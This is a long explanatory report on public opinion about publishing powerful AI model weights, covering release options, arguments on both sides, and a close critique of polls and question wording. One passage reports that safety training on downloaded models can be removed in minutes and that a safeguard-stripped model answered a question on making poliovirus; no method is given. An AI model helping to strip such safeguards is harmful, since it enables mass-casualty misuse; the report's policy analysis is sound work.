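# Public opinion and public consultation on releasing the weights of powerful AI models

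## What is decided when model weights are released, and how the public can be asked

A trained AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. Its developer can keep the weights on private servers and sell access to the model, or publish them as files for anyone to download. Developers and governments have argued over which is right for the most powerful models since at least July 2023, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" (Krikorian, 2026, *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*). Both sides often claim public support. Judging those claims requires knowing what a release involves, what the alternatives are, and how far a poll, a panel or a government consultation can represent the public.

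### Weights, and what a download allows

*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes weights as the billions of numerical values left behind when code running on specialised chips works through the training data. The code fixes the model's structure, and the weights determine what the model knows and how well it performs. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Many developers announce models but never publish their weights.

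A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's service. The user sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, and the developer can filter the request, record it or close the user's account. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it further on their own examples, but only through the service.

Someone who has downloaded the weights needs no such permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists what follows. Downloaders can run the model on their own machines, where nobody else sees their data, and they can study it closely or adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting. By the same technique they can also train away the refusals that the developer built in. Hardware sets a practical limit. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, as Hedlin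 (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes, while the most capable can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, by the estimate of Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer withholds other parts. The press often calls such models "open source", but strictly that term means a release that also includes what people need to study, change and rebuild the model. Many developers think this must include the training data, as Young (2026) explains in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, although others doubt that distributing such large datasets is practical. For its Llama models, for example, Meta published the weights and the code for running them, but withheld the training code and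 attached a restrictive licence. Nobel and colleagues call it "open-washing" when developers claim credit for openness for releases of this kind.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model from every user. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer cannot do this once the weights are published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which hinders casual misusers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that determined people will still find copies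 that others have stored or posted elsewhere. Nor can the developer correct a fault for every user at once, as the host of a closed model can. It can only publish a better version and hope that people adopt it.

People disagree about how much this matters. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, because that power comes from the service contract, and that the attackers people fear were never customers. His argument is persuasive where comparable open models already exist, but less so where a closed model is well ahead of every open one, because the service is then the only lawful way to use its abilities. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that governments can still enforce rules on a published model, because most people would get it from a hosting platform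 or run it on rented servers, and a government can give orders to the companies that provide either. This seems right for models that need millions of dollars of hardware, but it is much less persuasive for one that fits on a laptop.

### What "restrict" and "release" can mean

Between forbidding publication and leaving it alone lie several policies, and most of them can be combined.

| Option | What the developer may do | What still needs deciding |
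|---|---|---|
| Ban | Publish no weights of the models covered | Which models, and whether the ban also covers using weights from abroad |
| Capability threshold | Publish models below a set level of ability | Where the line lies and who measures it |
| Testing before release | Publish after the model has gone through tests | Who tests, and what happens after a failure |
| Access for vetted users | Hand the weights to approved researchers or institutions | Who approves them, and how they guard the files |
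| Delay | Publish later, or to progressively larger groups | How long, and what finding would stop the process |
| Unrestricted publication | Publish at once, to anyone | Nothing before release |

Some of these options are already in use. According to Nobel and colleagues, OpenAI has given the British government's AI safety institute tightly controlled access to weights. The usual argument for delay, or "staged release", is that a smaller group may find a flaw before everyone has the weights.

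People who argue professionally about open-weight models seldom simply support or oppose them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that the company had never sought to ban the category. In the same post, he calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and praises proposals that would exempt weaker ones. MacCarthy also thinks a general ban is a terrible idea, but wants the law to forbid any particular model that fails its tests. Either could honestly answer yes or no if asked only whether they support "restricting" open-weight AI.

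A whole population can be divided in the same way. Suppose 30 per cent of people want no powerful model's weights published, 40 per cent would allow publication after a test, and 30 per cent would allow it without conditions. Campaigners for restriction could then truthfully say that 70 per cent want limits on release, while campaigners for openness could truthfully say that 70 per cent would let developers release.

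### The case for openness and the case against

Supporters of openness point out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If only a few firms can pay that and all of them keep their weights private, everyone else has to rent access to their models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed, argues that published weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and that the resulting competition lowers prices. Customers can also keep their data in house and avoid being locked in to one supplier. On safety, the letter argues that outsiders can examine an open model and find its weaknesses, that defenders against cyberattack need tools as good as the attackers', and that relying on a handful of closed systems creates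 single points of failure. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules penalising open models would cede leadership in them to other countries.

Opponents of unrestricted release reply that anyone free to adapt a model can also remove its safeguards. The letter itself concedes that developers cannot control weights after release. MacCarthy reports that removing the safeguards can take minutes, and describes a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked a model altered in this way how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked. Amodei considers biology the worst case because an attacker with a capable model might move quickly while a vaccine takes years, so broad access would help attackers more than defenders. Leading open-weight models are also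 close behind the best closed ones; Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that puts the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. Developers can make tampering harder, notably by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world performance of such defences as unknown. Much of the disagreement is therefore about two factual questions: how much a given release adds to what bad actors can already do, and whether outside scrutiny prevents more harm than misuse causes.

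### Three things called "what the public wants"

Few people have followed any of this, so how they are asked matters more than usual. The term "public opinion" covers three quite different kinds of evidence.

A poll of a representative sample estimates how the whole population would answer a question today. No other method supports a statement such as "most adults say they would allow this". If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people give some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,000 people and an even split, this is about three percentage points. But the formula measures only the error from random sampling. It does not account for slanted wording, and it understates the error in polls that recruit volunteers online and then adjust the results to match the census. It also does not distinguish settled views from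 non-attitudes, which are answers that respondents with no prior opinion make up on the spot. This last problem is probably the largest in polls about model weights, because many respondents will be meeting the term for the first time.

One response is to brief people before asking their opinion. In a citizens' assembly, organisers draw a group by lot to mirror the population, and its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a larger random sample before and after briefing and discussion, to measure how views change. Both methods can show what ordinary people conclude once they understand the choice, and what conditions they would attach. A panel can recommend "publish, but only after independent tests", for example, even if no one offered that option. Neither method shows what the public thinks now, because the briefing makes participants untypical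 of the public. A panel of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if everyone invited took part, and many decline. The result also depends on who chose the witnesses and what the organisers put on the agenda. If nobody raised open release, a panel that doesn't mention it may still care about it.

A government can also issue a request for comment, which invites anyone to send written views on a policy question. The responses can be the best source of arguments and technical detail, and they show which groups care enough to spend time on the matter. But respondents choose to take part rather than being sampled, so the results have no margin of error. If 900 of 1,000 comments favour openness, we can safely conclude only that supporters of openness wrote 900 comments, and one organised campaign could account for most of them. Companies and trade associations have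 staff to write comments, unlike parents and pensioners. The same caution applies to open letters and to appeals such as the Business Software Alliance's call in December 2026 for American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). The people behind these appeals may well be right, but we can learn little about what everybody else thinks from counting signatures.

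### Who decides now

The developer usually decides whether to release a model's weights, often for commercial reasons. Nobel and colleagues say developers keep weights closed to preserve a competitive edge or to curb misuse. Webster explains that Chinese start-ups gain attention, investment and recruits by publishing their weights, and that a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve all their users themselves.

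Governments set the outer limits on releasing model weights, and so far these have been loose. The European Union's AI Act places lighter duties on certain models with openly available weights. The United States relies on a voluntary White House testing framework. It apparently left out open-weight models at first, but officials were reportedly preparing to include them, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

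Most of the capable open-weight models, however, are Chinese, so many of the important decisions are made by companies in Hangzhou or Beijing and the officials who oversee them. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, and infers from the releases up to August 2026 that it had not yet seen an unacceptable risk in them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, cites a July Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their most advanced models, up to and including a bar on public release. By the end of October the Chinese government had announced draft export controls, which CNAS read as a possible turn away from the government's long support for open weights.

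## Polls that ask directly about open release

Direct poll questions are about open release itself, such as whether developers should publish powerful models, while indirect ones are about other topics, such as safety testing or exports, and readers must infer views on release from the answers. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI, but very few direct ones about open release. The best documented of these dates from September 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest.

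### The AI Policy Institute's poll of September 2023

Between 2 and 6 September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 American voters online for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank. AIPI's press release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, reports that 47 per cent opposed open sourcing powerful AI models and 23 per cent supported it. According to AI Impacts' catalogue *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024), respondents read brief arguments and then said whether or not "we should open source powerful AI models". Neither the press release nor the catalogue reproduces those arguments, so readers cannot tell whether the case for openness was presented fairly. Of the 45 surveys in the catalogue, this is the only one with a recorded answer about open release.

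Voters were judging a very new technology. A Monmouth telephone poll in January 2023 found that only 60 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems, according to the same catalogue. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, dates Meta's first openly downloadable Llama model to 18 July 2023, less than seven weeks before YouGov began its interviews. Few respondents can have knowingly used an open-weight model, and none had seen models as capable as those developers now publish.

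AI Impacts describes AIPI, the poll's sponsor, as a "pro-caution advocacy organization", and AIPI promised in its press release to campaign for guardrails on AI and on the development of superintelligence. A year later, in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would use polling to build relationships with lawmakers. A finding that voters distrust open release supports these aims. This does not mean YouGov miscounted, since a sponsor has more influence over which questions the pollster asks, which arguments respondents read first and which result goes in the headline. Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, said the poll made it "crystal clear" that Americans favoured caution and were wary of powerful models spreading to anyone who could get hold of them.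 But more than half of the sample did not express opposition on the question about open sourcing.

In a note at the end of the release, AIPI explains that open sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights. It left out the word "weights" because it expected most respondents not to know it, and accepted "a slight cost of technical precision". This was a sensible choice for a question that people answer in seconds, but the loss of precision may have been more than slight. "Open source" can suggest readable code, free use or general transparency, and the published results do not show which of these a respondent had in mind. Someone who opposed releasing a company's software might have had no view on releasing a model's weights.

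### What the result can support

The two published figures add up to 70 per cent, so about 30 per cent of voters took neither side. Opponents, at 47 per cent, were the largest group but not a majority. Among voters who picked a side, 67 per cent (47/70) were opposed. An advocate can quote that figure honestly only by adding that it describes voters who picked a side, because it would be false to say that two thirds of all voters oppose open release.

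If the uncommitted 30 per cent all had to choose, supporters of openness would need 27 of those 30 percentage points to draw level, while opponents would need only slightly more than three to reach a majority. The poll is therefore good evidence that opponents outnumbered supporters among American voters in 2023, but weak evidence that most voters were opposed.

AIPI reports a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points for its 1,118 respondents, while the usual formula for a simple random sample of that size gives 2.9. The most likely reason for the difference is weighting. When a pollster has too few people from some group, it counts their answers more heavily, which makes the estimate less stable because it depends more on fewer people. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows compared with a simple random sample of the same size.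 Here it is (3.2/2.9)², or about 1.2, so the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 940 people.

The gap between the two sides needs its own margin of error, which is 1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*), where *a* is the share opposed, *b* the share in favour and *n* the effective sample size. With *a* = 0.47, *b* = 0.23 and *n* = 940, this comes to about five points. The lead of 24 points could plausibly have been from 19 to 29, and the "2:1 margin" in AIPI's headline from about 1.7 to 2.4 to one. Sampling error alone could not have produced a lead of this size, though the arguments or the phrase "open source" may have pushed people one way.

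The same sponsor, AIPI, had polled 1,001 voters with YouGov in July 2023. AI Impacts lists seven questions from that survey on whether and how firmly to regulate AI, all of which followed brief arguments. The more cautious answer led by 38 to 67 points on those questions, compared with 24 on open sourcing. Between 15 and 27 per cent took neither side, a smaller share than on open sourcing. The lead on open sourcing may have been smaller because the arguments for openness persuaded some voters or because more people had no opinion, and the figures fit either explanation.

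In the September poll, 71 per cent preferred caution about AI's risks and 29 per cent worried that too much caution would mean losing its benefits. Those figures leave nobody undecided, which suggests that respondents had to pick one of the two positions, with no "not sure" option. More people gave uncommitted answers on open sourcing, but comparing the two results is misleading because the difference may be due to the question format alone.

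### Other questions put to Americans

AIPI polled on the subject again a year later, in California. Critics had objected to its earlier polling on SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety protocols and audits from developers of large AI models. Colson therefore wrote the new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters through online panels on 13 and 14 September 2024, with a stated margin of error of 3.5 points.

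One question in the poll comes close to the dispute over open release. Asked which worried them more, 54 per cent chose bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, 31 per cent chose the concentration of power within Big Tech and closed-source models, and 15 per cent chose neither. The 23-point lead has a margin of error of about six points. Among people who picked a side, the split was 64 to 36, close to the 67 to 33 in the poll that AIPI designed without an opponent's help. The two polls asked different questions of different electorates, so the comparison is limited, but it gives no sign that a sceptic's help with the wording changed the results much.

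The question also measures worry rather than policy preference, since a voter may fear criminals more than monopolies and still think that publishing models helps defenders. The press release summarises the question without quoting it, so the exact wording is uncertain. In the same poll, 62 per cent supported SB 1047 and 25 per cent opposed it, after reading, among other things, that opponents thought it would harm open-source AI. Respondents were judging a package of duties for developers, and any effect on openness was only one disputed consequence.

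TIME reported that an AIPI survey of Americans from late June 2024 suggested broad scepticism about "open-source" AI. Colson told the magazine that voters thought stopping AI development was not a real option and giving industry free rein was risky, and that they overwhelmingly chose development with guardrails when a poll offered it. If that is right, a question that offers only "should" and "should not" leaves out the answer many people would prefer. Another American poll, by AIPI and Politico in July 2024, also asked directly about open models and is mainly interesting for its wording.

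An Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in July 2023 used the word "weights", but in a question about security. AI Impacts lists it among eight items on voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. Ipsos asked about companies investing in safeguards to protect model weights, which it described as "the most important part of an AI system", and found 72 per cent in support and 16 per cent opposed. A person can want a company to guard the weights it has chosen to keep private and still be happy for another company to publish its own, so this result does not show opposition to open release. Support for the eight commitments ranged from 64 to 77 per cent, with an average of 71. Respondents seem to have approved of them all at much the same rate, and probably few were thinking about weights in particular.

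No American poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the general public directly about open release, even though the political argument over open-weight models intensified in those years. Pollsters have mostly asked about testing. For example, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports 89 per cent support for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), the questionnaire from a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, covers testing, exports and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, but none of its first 31 questions mentions open weights. Claims made in late 2026 that Americans favour or oppose open release are therefore probably based on polls more than two years old, or on inferences from questions about something else.

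These polls also don't measure opinion outside the United States. People in China, whose companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, may view open release differently from people in Britain or India, where businesses largely depend on models from abroad.

### Surveys of developers and businesses

Organisations that survey programmers and managers have been more willing to ask about openness. Stack Overflow's *Open-source AI* reports what users of the programming question-and-answer site think of open-source AI. Public First's *Capability, control and growth achieving sovereignty through open-source ai* draws on a survey of British businesses. In 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published its first report on the state of open-source AI, based partly on a survey of developers. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, gives more detail on how the survey was conducted. McKinsey's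 *Open source technology in the age of AI* presents an earlier, similar survey.

| Survey | Who paid or ran it | Who answered | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Stack Overflow | Over 1,000 developers and technologists | March 2025 |
| McKinsey | McKinsey, with the Mozilla Foundation | Over 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries | 2025 |
| Public First | Meta paid; Public First ran it | 541 senior decision-makers in UK businesses | 27 November to 8 December 2025 |
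| Mozilla | Mozilla; fieldwork by SlashData, according to Carey | "950+" developers according to Mozilla, 1,494 according to Carey | May 2026, according to Carey |

Eighty-six per cent of Stack Overflow's respondents agreed that open-source AI serves the public's best interest. More of them trusted open-source AI than proprietary AI, both for development work (61 against 47 per cent) and for learning or personal projects (66 against 52 per cent). But 44 per cent considered open-source AI a security risk, while 48 per cent did not.

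If the same developers answered both questions, at least 30 per cent of them (86 + 44 − 100) said both that open-source AI serves the public interest and that it is a security risk. That is at least two thirds of those who saw a risk. Some voters who see a risk may also favour openness, so a poll that asks only about risk cannot show whether people support open release.

Public First interviewed people at director level or above who were responsible for a key area of their business. It weighted the answers partly by how many employees work in firms of each type, so large companies count for more than their share of all firms. In the poll, 76 per cent of businesses said they would be more likely to adopt open-source AI tools made for their industry if more were available and the guidance were clearer. Most buyers would be more likely to use almost any product under those conditions, so the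 figure is weak evidence of what businesses think about openness itself.

A better question in the same survey asked managers whether they would open-source an AI tool that their own firm had built. One in five said they would definitely consider it, 28 per cent said they probably or definitely would not, and roughly half fell in between. The most common reason for unwillingness was concern about security and misuse. These managers were thinking of business tools, which are far less powerful than the models that worry governments, and they had commercial secrets to protect. Even so, they were noticeably less keen to publish their own tools than to use what others had published.

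Krikorian cites Mozilla's report for the figure that 79 per cent of developers now build with open models. This measures what developers do, and a developer might choose an open model because it is cheap but still think the law should stop the most dangerous ones from being published. The conflicting sample sizes also leave some doubt about whom the figure describes. A random sample of either size would have a margin of error of only two to three points, but some questions may have gone to only part of the sample, or the two accounts may count respondents differently. Until that is clear, the figure is best read as covering only the developers who answered this question.

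### A poll of experts

Björkegren cites a 2025 YouCongress poll that asked AI experts whether to ban future open-source models that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction. He describes the experts as split, but gives no percentages and does not explain who they were. Although the question grants that the models could help to cause mass death, a respondent could vote no for several reasons. Some may oppose bans of any kind or doubt that one would work, and others may think that "can be used" would cover any model able to explain chemistry. Without the numbers or the method, the poll shows only that some experts were on each side.

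The title of Björkegren's paper could also mislead someone looking for opinion data. His evidence comes from the prices of US government bonds around the release dates of 47 AI models. Long-term yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. This may show that investors expect different economic effects from the two kinds of release, although Björkegren allows for other explanations. It does not show which kind investors prefer.

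### Why users and voters differ, and who paid for the answers

In Stack Overflow's survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought open-source AI was good for the public, while among voters polled in 2023, opponents of open sourcing powerful models outnumbered supporters two to one. Part of the difference comes from who was in the sample. Some 82 per cent of Stack Overflow's respondents had at least some experience with open-source technology, and 57 per cent said they enjoyed maintaining open-source projects or giving feedback on them. They knew open source as a way of working that had served them well for years, whereas many of the voters would have first met the term in connection with AI.

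The groups also stand to gain and lose different things. A developer who downloads a model benefits at once. A car manufacturer, for example, told Public First that it prefers to run models on its own servers when data must not leave the company. The possible harms would fall on everybody, including people who never download anything. Someone who benefits directly can reasonably give the benefit more weight than someone who mainly shares the risk. The developers may still be right, and they know more than most voters about what the models can do, but their answers cannot substitute for the public's.

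The questions differed as well. AIPI asked about "powerful" models and about what "we" should do, which invites people to think as citizens about dangerous technology. Stack Overflow and Public First asked about open-source AI in general and about tools for work, most of which are not powerful enough for anyone to propose banning. A developer could agree with Stack Overflow's statement and oppose open sourcing in AIPI's poll without contradiction. Nobody seems to have asked both groups the same question, so how much they actually disagree is unknown.

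Nearly every sponsor had something to gain from the answers. Meta, which has invested heavily in its Llama models, commissioned a report from Public First that includes two case studies of organisations using Llama and a third on Meta's own grants to people building with it. The report recommends a tax credit for firms that release open-source AI, costing £69 million a year, and official guidance to correct the "myth" that such AI is riskier. This is in tension with the report's own finding about why firms hesitate to publish. Meta had also paid for an earlier Linux Foundation study of the economic benefits, which *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) introduced as a review of existing evidence. Critics responded by accusing the company of open-washing, according to ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*.

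Mozilla signed the July 2026 open letter in favour of open weights, and Krikorian used its figures in an article urging developers to build on open tools. Stack Overflow's interest is less direct. A thriving open-source community is good for its business because, by its own count, 40 per cent of the 1,000 most common topic tags on its questions over the previous year related to open-source software. AIPI had the opposite interest. Of these surveys, only the 2024 California poll is known to have had someone from each side of the argument write the questions together.

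## Writing and reading a poll question on model weights

The writer of a poll question on model weights has to decide what to call the weights, how much to explain, whether to specify "powerful" models, which arguments and alternatives to offer, and whether to allow "not sure" as an answer. Each of these choices can change the result by more than the usual three-point margin of error. Readers can check the same choices when judging a poll.

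### Why many answers have no opinion behind them

A question's wording matters most when respondents have no opinion on the subject. People seldom refuse to answer a question about something unfamiliar. They look for clues in it, such as a word that sounds dangerous or an option that sounds moderate, and base their answer on those. Such an answer, called a non-attitude, looks the same in the results as a considered opinion, although the same person might answer differently next week.

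In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed opinion research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They described a field where non-attitudes, answers from people who have no real opinion on the question, are likely. Many surveys assume that respondents are familiar with AI instead of measuring it. Few use validated questions, which researchers have tested to check that they measure what they are meant to. The review covers mainly American and British work, and the researchers warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

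Those warnings concern AI in general, and weights are much more obscure. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 31 per cent of American adults in the summer of 2025 said they had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. To have a view on open release, a person also needs to know what publishing a model involves. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) worried about "pseudo-opinions" even in a poll on pausing AI research, because the topic was complicated and probably new to most respondents.

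The wording of a question can produce a majority for a ban even when the respondents who hold a view are evenly split. Suppose a share *h* of respondents hold a view, a fraction *t* of those respondents favour a ban, and a fraction *q* of everyone else picks the ban because of a cue in the wording. The poll's result will be *ht* + (1 − *h*)*q*. If 40 per cent hold a view and are evenly split, and 70 per cent of the others choose the ban because it sounds prudent, the result is 62 per cent for a ban (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7). A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the effect of the wording.

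### "Open source", "open weight" or neither

Most people who have heard of open AI probably heard of it in the news. *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics* (Paris, Guo and Moon, 2025) analysed 223 articles published between January 2020 and March 2025 by four American newspapers, France's Le Monde and China Daily. Of the 156 articles in English, 146 used "open source" to describe an AI model or system, and only four used "open weight" or "open weights".

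The newspapers also explained the term in ways that fit software better than AI. Of 92 definitions of openness, 35 said people could do something with the source code and only six mentioned weights. Forty-seven said something was free or people could use it freely, and 33 said anyone could do so. One article called the DeepSeek app "completely open-source", but DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model and kept the app proprietary. Some articles said that open models let researchers inspect the training data, but very few of the models they called open do.

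The coverage was also more favourable than not. Of the articles, 66 per cent mentioned at least one benefit to society and 32 per cent mentioned at least one risk, but the balance varied widely between papers. China Daily was consistently positive and supplied almost a quarter of the sample, so the overall figures overstate how favourable the coverage was for American or French readers. The study ends before the arguments of 2026, which may have made the term "open-weight" more common.

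A respondent who recognises "open source" is likely to think of free software that anyone can inspect. That probably increases support, some of it for things a weight release doesn't provide. The effect cannot be overwhelming, since opponents outnumbered supporters when the AI Policy Institute (2023) asked about open sourcing powerful models. "Open weight" is more accurate, but it means nothing to most people, so it encourages guessing. Specialists have changed their usage too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts how developers first called such models "open source" and then argued over whether the label was right. A trend across polls from before and after that argument may partly reflect the change in vocabulary.

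Changing a label does not always change the answers. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 American survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which it made little difference whether a question about everyday applications used "AI", "robots" or both. It is not known whether "open source" and "open weight" are as interchangeable, but a pollster could find out by using each term with a random half of the sample. Until then, the safest course is to avoid both terms and write that a company lets anyone download a complete copy of its model. Even "release" is ambiguous, because companies also use it when they open a closed model to paying customers.

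### How much to explain

A description in a poll question has to be short but give people enough information to answer, and whatever it includes will affect the result. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". In that poll, 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and 41 per cent expected more harm. About three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that phrase and found that 48 per cent expected more good and 31 per cent expected more harm. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might have made people imagine something frightening.

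The description cannot explain the whole difference, however. Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options, and the two pollsters got different results even where their wording was nearly the same. Monmouth found 55 per cent in favour of a federal agency regulating AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while Rethink Priorities found 70 per cent. Different samples or the months between the polls could explain a gap of that size. A difference between two polls on open weights is therefore weak evidence of a wording effect unless one pollster tried both versions on random halves of the same sample.

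When a poll question explains weights, telling people that the company cannot take a model back is most likely to push them towards restriction. Telling them that copies are free and that users can keep their data to themselves is most likely to push them towards openness. A fair description includes one fact of each kind, preferably in the same sentence. Longer explanations lead to better-informed answers, but from respondents who are less typical of the public.

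### Whether to say "powerful"

The word "powerful" probably makes people more likely to favour restriction, because it suggests danger before they consider the question. Leaving it out has the opposite effect, since respondents may then picture a tool that tidies up emails. The answer also becomes less useful, because hardly anyone proposes to stop companies publishing weak models. Paris and colleagues make the related point that publishing a model that makes deepfakes will probably do society more harm than publishing one that sorts films by genre.

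What counts as "powerful" also changes, so an identical question would now be about more capable models than in 2023. Poll writers can address this with a comparison, such as "as capable as the best AI models available today", because later readers can look up which models those were. Writers should avoid phrases such as "models that could help terrorists", which take a side on a disputed fact.

### Which arguments to give each side

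It is reasonable to give respondents arguments about an unfamiliar subject, but people are easily persuaded by whichever argument they read. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 83 per cent found the first argument for government testing of AI convincing, and 60 per cent found the first argument against it convincing, so at least 43 per cent (83 + 60 − 100) found both convincing. A poll that showed these respondents only one of the arguments would probably persuade many of them.

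A poll question can give both sides equal space but unequal arguments. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked whether to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to China and other adversaries, and gave each side three sentences. Supporters warned that terrorists could use American models in cyber and biological attacks. Detractors said that the rules would hurt innovation and small companies, and would be hard to enforce without threatening open source models and raising costs. Respondents read about a mass-casualty risk on one side and mostly commercial drawbacks on the other. They also read that enforcement might threaten open source models, but not why anyone would value those models.

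Adding a counterargument to a poll question may change the answers less than expected. Rethink Priorities tried to improve on YouGov polls from the same spring, in which 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause on some AI research. It wrote that "some" technology leaders had called for the pause, rather than more than 1,000 as in one YouGov version, and added the view of leaders who disagreed. It found 51 per cent support and thought its more neutral wording might explain the drop. But one of YouGov's three versions had also included a short opposing statement, and 60 per cent of respondents to that version still supported the pause.

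The names in a question can matter as much as the reasons. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey found Democrats and Republicans only two to six points apart on its main safety proposals. When the institute polled on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that President Trump signed with six AI companies, 88 per cent of Republicans and 60 per cent of Democrats supported it. Some of that 28-point gap may be due to the contents of the pledge, but much of it seems to reflect approval or disapproval of the president. A question on weights that names Trump, Meta or Elon Musk would also pick up views about them.

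### Which alternatives to offer

China is the name most likely to appear in a question about open models, and its effect depends on which option mentions it. In July 2024 Politico reported an AIPI poll in which voters put safety above staying ahead of China by 15 points. They also preferred, by 43 points, secure models that keep AI from China to less secure ones that might protect free speech. A voter worried about China had a reason to choose speed in the first question and security in the second.

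The second question is a poor guide to opinion on open release for other reasons too. It describes one kind of model as less secure, which supporters of openness dispute. The benefit it gives is that these models "might" protect free speech, but supporters usually cite competition, research and privacy. A voter could reject that trade-off and still want companies to publish their weights.

Two other polls got opposite results when they asked about caution and competition with China. TIME reported an AIPI survey from late June 2024 in which 50 per cent preferred safety restrictions and 23 per cent preferred trying to outpace China. When Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and responsible development "even if this meant other countries like China taking the lead", 43 per cent chose the frontier and 35 per cent chose responsible development. Stating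 that possible consequence may have reduced support for caution, though the pollsters and samples also differed.

AIPI's June 2026 survey gives cleaner evidence, because the same 1,007 likely voters chose between different pairs of the same three policies on data centres. AIPI described the ban in the same words each time: "new data centers would not be allowed to be built in your community". It published the full wording and results.

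| Pair on offer | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| AI guardrails, or no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |

Support for the ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards, so at least 19 per cent of voters chose the ban only when the other option had none. They may have disliked the lack of safeguards more than the ban. Sampling error cannot explain a fall of this size among the same respondents. But the safeguards could include worker retraining as well as safety requirements, and a more basic set might have won over fewer people.

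The pairings are easy to mix up, even for the pollster. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) states that majorities of Democrats (72 per cent) and Republicans (76 per cent) accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from the last pair in the table, which did not include a ban as an option. When a ban was available, 44 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose the regulated data centre. AIPI's website also reports "majority support" for a data centre with guardrails, but 47 per cent chose it when the alternative was a ban.

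A question on banning open weights has the same weakness. Suppose again that the public is split 30–40–30 between a ban, publication after a test and publication without conditions, and that the middle group prefers a ban to publication without conditions. The ban wins by 70 to 30 if the poll's only other option is publication without conditions, but loses by 30 to 70 if the only other option is publication after a test, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Readers can therefore learn little from a report that "70 per cent would ban open weights" unless they know which alternatives the poll offered.

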